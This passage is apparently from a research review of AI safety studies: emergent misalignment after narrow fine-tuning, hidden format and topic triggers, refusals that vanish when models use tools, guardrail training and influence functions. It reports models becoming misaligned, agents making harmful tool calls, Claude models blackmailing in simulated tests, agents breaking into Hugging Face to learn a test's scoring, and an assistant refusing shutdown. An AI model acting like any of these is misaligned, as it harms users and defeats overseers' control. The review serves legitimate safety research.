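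Results from other training data rule out a general threshold at that size. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical advice became misaligned, including small ones, although many of the test sentences also concerned harm and safety. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after training on bad advice, but only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code. The security-course control produced rates of 4.5% to 8.0%, so the contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o did not appear.

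Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with size. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the proportion of answers that show the behaviour. If deception rises from 50% to 70%, Δ is 0.4, because the model has moved 40% of the way from its original rate to the maximum. The averages over all behaviours and datasets were:

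| Model | Weights | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The two extreme results may have special causes. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the added weights in LoRA training may have had less influence on it. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and included no model above 70 billion weights, so they didn't test the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found the strongest effects. Llama-3.3-70B came second in their study but showed no misalignment in Schreiber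 and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment, which suggests the data can matter as much as the model.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each open model during its 40 or so training steps. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found the latest version that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. On average, these versions had learned 93% of the task of writing insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% in one run and all of it in the other after only eight steps. In two of the seven runs, stopping early enough to avoid misalignment meant learning only 75% or 87% of the task.

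OpenAI doesn't give customers intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned it at 3% of the default learning rate. The alignment gap between the secure-code and insecure-code versions fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

These results support their view that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long, at least with insecure code. With medical advice, however, misalignment appeared when the models had made, on average, only 39% of their progress on the task, and no run could avoid it while keeping 90% of its task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment generally grew as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, but none gave clearly better alignment at the same or a lower loss.

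Early stopping also protects only against behaviour that the developer measures. Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant decline on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, in 13 runs. Early stopping avoided the decline in 11 of them. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned 6% of the task.

### A persona already in the model

Nadaf argues that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character that the model can already represent. For each token, each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model in this study, the list has 5,120 numbers. Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected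 how the speaker had been described.

For each of four domains, including code and sports, Nadaf found the four main directions of this difference. Together they form a subspace, a small part of the range of possible activations. The subspaces for different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would, even before any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf then removed the shared persona subspace throughout fine-tuning with the formula

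h′ = h − UUᵀh

where h is the list of activations and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1. For example, suppose h is (5, 0) and there is only one direction, (0.6, 0.8). The part of h along that direction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4).

| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
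| Fine-tuning with a random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% |
| Original model with the persona subspace added | Up to 45.4% |

The result is strong evidence that the subspace can influence misalignment, because Nadaf intervened in both directions and included random controls. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the training domain. The intervention may have left the model unable to learn any bad character, which would prevent the broad effect without explaining why narrow training causes it. The random subspace also probably carried much less of the model's normal activity than the one removed, and Nadaf didn't test one that carried as much.

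If different kinds of bad data strengthen the same persona, varied bad data could be more convincing evidence for that persona. Nadaf tested this by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains and measuring the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It rose by 128.2 nats, compared with 115.6 when Nadaf merged four separately trained models and 115.2 after equally varied benign data. Training on the domains together therefore added about 13 nats.

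The increase is less clear in the model's written answers, which were misaligned 26.9% of the time after training on four domains and 15.4% on average after training on one. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The rate was higher, at 41.0%, after training on only code and finance. The probability of aligned answers also rose, and when Nadaf took this into account, the comparison with the merged model reversed.

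### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They argue that misalignment spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data, as any other lesson would. To measure resemblance, they used the model's activations before fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cos(p, c)

Here p is the activation for a test prompt and c is the average activation for the training prompts. The distance is 0 if p and c point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

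Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from a public chatbot site, each of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They fine-tuned six open models with 14 billion to 32 billion weights on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Another model then scored how evil each answer was. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 for the fine-tuned models and −0.07 for the original models.

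This relationship is strong partly because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. Behaviour on a single prompt is harder to predict. They also reported the layer with the best correlation, though many other layers gave similar results. For the three datasets of bad advice, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which could itself leave more room for evil answers. Distance did not reliably predict how paraphrasing a question would change the answer.

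Their evidence against a general persona comes from comparing fine-tuned models. For each model, they found the direction in its activations that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model instead raised them to 15.28%.

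The format of the training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code completion instead of advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also told the original models to be evil. In four models, this produced many evil answers but no consistent relationship with distance, so it didn't reproduce the effect of fine-tuning.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

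The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Nadaf compared three fine-tuned models, all trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained on bad advice. The papers disagree mainly about code. Nadaf found that code shared the persona subspace before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on code developed a different direction.

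*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a result between these positions. Separately fine-tuned models had attention heads (units within the attention blocks) associated with misalignment at the same three locations. The activations at those locations were partly interchangeable, which suggests a common mechanism but also some dependence on the training data.

A persona could explain Nadaf's result on spreading bad data, but spreading the data across four domains might also bring it closer to more of the test prompts, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

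A better test would remove the persona subspace while training a model on the same bad medical advice in two formats, ordinary advice and code. Researchers would first extract the subspace from advice alone. If removing it prevented misalignment in both formats, and removing an equally active part of the network did not, this would support the idea of a general persona. If removing it prevented misalignment only for advice, this would support the view that misalignment depends on the particular training data. Both groups could run the test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they have already used. Domingues and colleagues note that nobody has yet compared the competing explanations using the same models, data and training.

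### Bad examples in a mixture

Every fine-tuning example in the original experiment was bad, but ordinary training data is mixed, so the effect of diluting the bad examples matters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in tests with 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared only when the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. An internal feature linked to a misaligned persona became active at 5%, before the behavioural tests detected any misalignment.

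Dubiński and colleagues showed that dilution can hide the behaviour without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful chat replies, then tested them on the original eight questions. With up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the researchers told the models to write each answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the coding data, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code.

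The chat examples probably taught the models to behave well in ordinary chat, while the code examples still determined their behaviour in anything that looked like code. GPT-4o's rate under the Python instruction was 25.0% at 90% insecure code and only slightly lower at 20%, so reducing the share of bad data did not reduce the hidden misbehaviour in proportion.

The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that contained poison only if they also contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

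Training on good data afterwards works better but still leaves some misalignment. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples, its misalignment was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python instruction.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected. One version tells the model it is a malicious, evil assistant, so that training is less likely to make it malicious when that instruction is absent. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a test in which inoculation cut misalignment from about 20% to 3%. But Dubiński and colleagues brought the behaviour back with harmless instructions, such as telling the model it was a truth-seeking AI.

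Developers can also try to remove the worst examples before training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones differ from model to model. A dataset cleaned for one model may therefore still be risky for another.

### From deliberately bad data to ordinary training

Training a model only on sabotage is an extreme test. It shows that a narrow dataset can change behaviour in unrelated conversations, but not how often ordinary training does so. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers to the same prompts. These controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so harmless narrow training is usually not enough to cause it.

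Some data that developers might use falls between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. The models may have learned something harmful from these answers or forgotten part of their earlier safety training. Comparing them with models trained on equally technical answers from another subject would help show whether chemistry was the cause.

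RL may also cause emergent misalignment, because it can reward a model for cheating even when nobody has written a bad example. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which emergent misalignment followed this kind of reward, including one in production RL. This is closer to ordinary development than training on deliberate sabotage, since a faulty automatic check can reward cheating by accident.

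The mixture experiments suggest that, in ordinary data, bad examples scattered at random through a large dataset may have little effect, while the same number of examples that share a format or topic could create a trigger that standard tests miss. Nobody has measured how few such examples are enough to create a trigger in a full-scale training run. A developer could find out by planting different-sized groups of them, completing all the usual training and then testing the model with prompts that resemble each group.

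## Safety training when the model moves from chat to tools and robots

Good behaviour learned in training can fail to carry over to new settings, unlike emergent misalignment, which spreads bad behaviour to conversations that the training never covered. A model may learn in chat to refuse a harmful request, then carry out the same request once it has tools.

### Why a refusal may not carry over

Safety training in chat makes a model more likely to write certain words, such as "I can't help with that". A tool-using agent also writes structured calls that name a tool and fill in its settings, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. Its input includes descriptions of the tools and often a record of earlier steps, so it can look quite unlike the conversations in which the model learned to refuse.

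The harm may also lie in a single step of a long task. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy up a customer database, and the twentieth of its thirty steps would send private records to an outside address. The agent has to stop after nineteen harmless steps. Training on agent tasks can make it less likely to stop, because that training usually rewards finished tasks or has the model imitate them.

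A robot outputs movements, which are even less like chat. If it was trained only on demonstrations of completed tasks, its training data contains no examples of declining to move.

### The same requests with and without tools

*AgentHarm* (2024), a set of harmful tasks for agents, provided early evidence that models refuse less often as agents than in chat. GPT-4o and Claude models refused more often when a reworded version of the task needed only a chat reply.

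In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between chat and tool use in five open models. They wrote 2,304 harmful and harmless prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and versions that gave the model tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. A program checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as leaving out a required authorisation.

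The main measure is the percentage of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, or 52%.

| Model | Weights | Refused in chat | Gap, all instructions | Gap, neutral instructions | Gap, safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
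| Mistral | 7 billion | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R | 7 billion | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Safety reminders in the system prompt narrowed the gap for every model but never closed it. Command R's low figure overstates its safety, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

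The prompts in the tool versions also named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by keeping the *AgentHarm* requests unchanged and varying only the instructions and tools around them. In one condition, they showed the model the relevant tools but told it to reply in ordinary prose. The refusal rates were:

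| Model | Chat | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

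Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools had little effect. Chat refusal rates were also a poor predictor of refusal rates with tools. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B had almost identical refusal rates in chat, but their rates differed by 24 points when they were told to act. Scoring may explain some of the difference between chat and the other conditions, because another model judged the chat replies while a program looked for tool calls in the other conditions.

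Proprietary models also refuse less often when they use tools, although the drop was smaller than for open models in a test of models that handle images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that the average rate of failing to refuse rose with tools from 22.1% to 26.3% for proprietary models and from 40.7% to 47.7% for open ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate without tools, at 13.6%, but its rate rose to 18.1% with them.

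These experiments don't show the gap consistently shrinking or growing with model size. In Rodríguez and colleagues' study, refusals dropped much less in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one (28 points versus 84), but more in the larger Qwen3 (67 versus 43) and Gemma (27 versus 16) models. Comparing models from the same family removes some differences in design and training, but one pair per family can't establish a trend.

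### Recognising harm without refusing

A model given tools might carry out a harmful request because it no longer detects the harm. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by finding a direction in each model's activations that separated harmful chat requests from harmless ones, then using it to score tool-use requests. A harmful request scored above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore still contained much of the information needed to detect harm.

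In chat, models refused most harmful requests even when the harm signal was weak, but with tools they tended to refuse only when it was much stronger. Among the third of harmful requests with the weakest signals, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

Gupta and colleagues tried to restore refusals during tool use. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal, then set the activation along it to the value it had in the matching chat. This stopped 13% to 34% of unsafe tool calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases the model made no call at all, and at least 80% of the calls that remained were unsafe. Increasing the activation further also blocked useful work. In Mistral and Llama, the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones.

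These results make it unlikely that a single weakened refusal signal explains the whole gap, but they don't show where the gap originates. Rodríguez and colleagues say it could come from pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training, tool-use training or some combination.

### Harmless agent training that lowers refusals

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, examined one of these stages, fine-tuning on agent tasks. They trained three open models on demonstrations of ordinary web browsing and, separately, of ordinary coding tasks. They also trained two proprietary models on the coding tasks. The results before and after training were:

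| Model and domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
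| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

The models completed more harmful tasks in all eight cases, but this doesn't always mean they lost restraint. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more harmful web tasks after training, so they probably completed more of them because they had become better at using websites. The loss of restraint is clearer in the coding tasks, where all five models refused less often, and in Llama's web tasks, where refusals fell from 20 of 63 to five.

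Hahm and colleagues then looked for a fix that did not require retraining. Llama's refusals nearly always began with a phrase such as "I cannot", and fine-tuning made these openings much less likely. When they started every response with "I can't", Llama refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

Their method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening. A language model proposes 100 openings in rounds of five, and the method scores each one on completing harmless tasks and refusing harmful ones. The chosen openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points on the web and 44.6 points in coding, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points. PING did better than adding safety instructions or worked examples to the prompt. It also worked alongside WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful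 requests:

| Protection in coding tasks | Llama refusals | Gemini refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard alone | 12.2% | 26.9% |
| PING alone | 35.6% | 69.5% |
| Both | 39.1% | 80.8% |

Even with both, the Llama agent failed to refuse about 60% of the harmful coding tasks. All these remedies are applied after fine-tuning. Adding examples of refused agent tasks to the training data would show whether the lack of such examples caused the problem.

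Training on reasoning may have a similar effect. Hahm and colleagues cite Lyu and others (2024), who found that fine-tuning on maths problems or medical knowledge made models more harmful. That result may not extend to the long RL runs that developers now use to improve reasoning. The comparisons of chat and tools don't settle this, because Gupta and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning, and Rodríguez and colleagues turned it off where they could.

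### Safety examples from more kinds of situation

In simulated tests, some of Anthropic's Claude models resorted to blackmail when acting as agents. *Teaching Claude why* reports a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic considered three explanations: its behavioural training had accidentally rewarded this conduct, other training had generalised badly, or the safety training had gaps. It now thinks the gaps were largely responsible, because most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat with no tool use.

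Anthropic then tried several kinds of training data and settled on examples unlike the blackmail test. In these examples, a user faces an ethically ambiguous situation and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or undermining oversight. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in the test. But a perfect score on one test does not rule out failures elsewhere, and Anthropic later published further examples of concerning behaviour in other simulated deployments.

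Languages present a similar problem of coverage. In an early experiment, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, trained a model with eight billion weights in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. They prepared three mixtures:

- The 0% mixture had 60,000 general examples and no safety data.
- The 15% mixture had about 35,500 examples, including about 5,500 on safety.
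- The 100% mixture had only the 5,457 safety examples.

With the 15% mixture, training the model to imitate preferred answers reduced harmful outputs by 56.6%. When the model then also learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the overall reduction was 54.7%. This second version beat the original model in 71% of comparisons on general tasks, so the safety gain did not require a loss of general quality. The three mixtures also differed in total size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the safety share.

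Training only on culture-specific harms reduced widely recognised harms by 77.8%, 11.6 points more than training on those harms directly. The effects of safety training can therefore transfer between topics. However, the main results cover only languages in the safety data, so they don't show what happens in other languages. Rodríguez and colleagues cite more recent evidence from Wang and others (2025) that internal directions related to refusal carry over between languages. Refusal may therefore transfer more easily to a new language than to a new kind of action, though nobody has compared the two in the same models.

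In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) widened the coverage of a guardrail, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. They started with a version of Qwen3Guard that has 0.6 billion weights. Its F1 score was 66 to 86 on chat tests but only 9.83 on ATBench, which uses records of agents' actions. F1 reaches 100 only if the guardrail finds every unsafe case and raises no false alarms. A version with four billion weights scored 8.28 on ATBench, so greater size alone did not help.

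Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote each one in several forms, including a user's request, a conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They trained the small guardrail to represent different forms of the same case in a similar way. Removing one form at a time from the training data gave these scores:

| Training data | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench |
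|---|---|---|
| All forms | 66.40 | 64.78 |
| Without user requests | 66.23 | 64.71 |
| Without conversations | 66.32 | 64.44 |
| Without several-agent records | 63.13 | 63.23 |
| Without single-agent records | 62.35 | 60.45 |

PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can detect when an agent's actions break a given policy. The single-agent records mattered most on both tests, but they made up 3,992 of the 8,482 training examples, so removing them left a much smaller dataset. Replacing them with the same number of chat examples would separate the effect of their form from that of their number.

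How the guardrail learned from the examples mattered more. Without the part of the training that aligned different forms of the same case, its ATBench score fell to 42.58. Scores on chat tests hardly changed after the full training, so the wider coverage caused little forgetting. The experiment is encouraging for separate safety checks, but a guardrail only judges actions, so the experiment does not show that an agent trained on the same cases would act more safely.

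### Safety in robot training data

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., September 2026) argues that developers can't wait until a robot is capable to work on its safety. Traditional robot safety deals with physical limits, such as avoiding collisions and excessive force. A household robot also must not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy or leave a blanket on a heater. Engineers can't list every such rule in advance, so the robot has to learn many of them from data.

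Current robot datasets mainly show experts completing tasks successfully. Sinha and colleagues want them to include failures, rare dangerous events and natural interactions with people, because a robot may not be able to predict a hazard it has never encountered. Collecting this data could endanger people. Web text and videos are safer sources, but they may contain private information or show bodies that move differently from the robot. Simulations that learn from data also struggle to produce rare events missing from that data.

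They expect later safeguards to have limits too. Testing and further training in the real world are slow and sometimes dangerous, and a guardrail for a robot that does many tasks has to recognize a similarly wide range of hazards. Hardware can also limit what software can do. For example, a robot with no sense of smell can't detect spoiled milk.

Sinha and colleagues base this argument on existing work, including studies in which robots acted on stereotypes or language models controlling robots risked violent and unlawful actions. They report no new experiment. Earlier results on robot models give their case some indirect support. Training on robot data almost destroyed some models' ability to answer questions about pictures, so it might also weaken what they had learned about hazards, although those studies didn't test this.

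Researchers could test the argument directly by training two copies of a robot model, one with recorded failures and one with the same number of extra successes, and then giving both the same safety training. If the copy trained with failures handled unfamiliar hazards better, that would be good evidence for starting with the data.

### The same error rate with more at stake

Giving a model new ways to act can increase the harm it does even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose a chat assistant and an agent each make one harmful error per 1,000 steps. The assistant completes a task in one reply, and users catch most of its mistakes before acting on them. The agent takes 30 steps per task and acts directly.

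| | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Steps per task | 1 | 30 |
| Harmful errors | 10 | 300 |
| Average cost of an error | £10 | £200 |
| Total cost | £100 | £60,000 |

The cost is 600 times as high, although the model is no less reliable at each step. To bring the cost back to £100 through reliability alone, the agent could make only one error in every 600,000 steps. Alternatively, the developer could require a person to approve large payments, which would lower the average cost of an error without changing the model.

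*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same relationship in physical systems as a "capability–risk duality". A face-recognition lock can misread a face, but a humanoid robot can also plan badly and injure someone when it acts on the plan. This supports one version of Reed and colleagues' prediction, in which the risk grows even if the training domains interact no more strongly than before.

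In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating caused harm outside their test by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. That explanation does not involve mixed training domains.

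## Tracing a behaviour to its training data and internal features

An ablation is the surest way to find out whether a training domain caused a behaviour, but it is expensive, so researchers also look for evidence in the model they already have. Influence functions estimate how much individual training documents contributed to an output. Researchers also use feature analysis to look for concepts inside the network and check which domains share them.

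### How influence functions score a document

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training document counted for slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. The formula is

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is the document, θ stands for the trained weights, and f is the output being studied, such as the log-probability of a particular reply. ∇f is the gradient of f, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the document. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss. If the document's weight in training rises by a small amount ε, f changes by about ε × I_f(z).

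The inverse of H reduces a document's score when the document mainly affects weights that can't change much without raising the loss on the rest of the training data. Suppose a network has two weights, with a curvature of 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and ∇f is (1, 1). Document A has a loss gradient of (−5, 0) and document B has one of (0, −1). Without the curvature, A would score 5 and B would score 1. With it, A scores 0.05 and B still scores 1. The gradient cosines that barely predicted the loss of maths ability also ignore curvature.

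### Making the calculation possible

For 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible in five steps:

1. They replaced H with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, then added a small constant to the curvature in every direction. H itself may have no usable inverse, because some directions are flat and training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum.
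2. They treated the layers as independent, which gives each layer its own, much smaller matrix.
3. They built each layer's matrix from two smaller ones and corrected the curvature in each direction, a technique with the abbreviation EK-FAC. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs about three million numbers instead of a trillion.
4. They analysed only the MLP blocks and left out the attention blocks.
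5. They compressed the gradients of the replies under study, so that they could calculate each document's gradient once and use it for dozens of replies.

Even then, calculating a gradient for every training document would have taken as much compute as pretraining. They therefore searched a sample of at least 10 million 512-token sequences, and probably missed some more influential than those they found.

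The first step also turns the score into an estimate of the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, with a penalty for moving far from its current weights and outputs. The score can't show what would happen if training ran again from the start, when an early document might change how the network organises everything it learns later. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the small adjustment, not against actual retraining.

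### More abstract influence in larger models

In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the model with 810 million weights, the 20 highest-scoring sequences shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or no connection with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had got used to having no local bishop. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top sequences included a science fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

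Influence also crossed languages more easily in larger models. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English sequences with the highest influence scores for each of two exchanges, then translated the exchanges into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that languages that helped each other did so a little more in larger models.

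If a story about a computer can affect how an assistant talks about itself, unwanted behaviour could also come from a domain that looks unrelated. However, the evidence is a few examples with estimated scores. The models Grosse and colleagues analysed were also smaller than the one behind the assistant and had only been pretrained. Their results therefore concern the replies a model could give before fine-tuning, and don't explain why the finished assistant gave a particular one.

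Surprisingly, a training sequence had a strong influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. When the order was reversed, its influence fell almost to zero.

### Checking the scores by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on small models whose training data they controlled. They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They studied questions that the full model got right and the other got wrong, since the removed sentences had probably made the difference. A good method should give those sentences the highest scores.

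The results depended heavily on the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern, but the figure was only 30% for words such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. A simple keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time, but influence functions did better on facts and on two of the four grammatical patterns. The version that ignored curvature was consistently the weakest.

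Many other high-scoring sentences were less directly connected. For facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both halves. Sentences about Paris alone may help a model guess the right answer, or they may have scored highly only because they shared a topic with the fact. To find out which, the researchers would have had to remove the high-scoring sentences and retrain the model.

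In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test for 15 grammatical phenomena, using five models with 67 million weights each. For each phenomenon, they set aside sentences that illustrate it directly and selected the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the data. Retraining without those 60,000 sentences always lowered accuracy more than retraining without the same number of similar sentences chosen at random. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

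They also found that removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on other phenomena in the same grammatical category by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 points on phenomena in different categories. Influence scores can therefore reveal real transfer, at least in small models.

The scores are less reliable for estimating the size of an effect, and Dai and colleagues say their experiment did not validate them for this purpose. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting the data.

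### Small effects and combinations

A list of the highest-scoring documents can also be misleading about which domain matters most. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. In a sample of 10 million sequences, that 1% is 100,000, which is too many to read.

Suppose ten science fiction stories each raise the log-probability of a reply by 0.05, while a million web pages each raise it by 0.000005. The stories have the ten highest scores, but they contribute 0.5 in total and the web pages contribute 5. Comparing domains therefore means adding up the scores in each, but a tiny error repeated across a million pages could reverse the result.

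Adding up scores also assumes that each document has the same effect whatever else is in the training data. Suppose two documents describe the same dangerous procedure, and a model can learn it from either. Removing one makes no difference, so a perfect estimate of each document's effect would be zero, even though removing both would prevent the model from learning the procedure. Dai and colleagues removed many sentences at once, but chose them by individual score, so they could still have missed redundant ones. Single-document scores could also miss effects that appear only in combination. OpenAI suspects that GPT-4o's sycophancy was such an effect.

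To trace a model's reply to its training data, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust the model to make the reply more likely, and separately to make that reply less likely. They then measure how each adjustment changes the loss on each training document. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence.

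*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that, with several methods available, people acting in bad faith could choose the one that supports their claims and ignore negative results from the others. For example, a company could publish only the scores that clear a disputed dataset.

### Fine-tuning and RL

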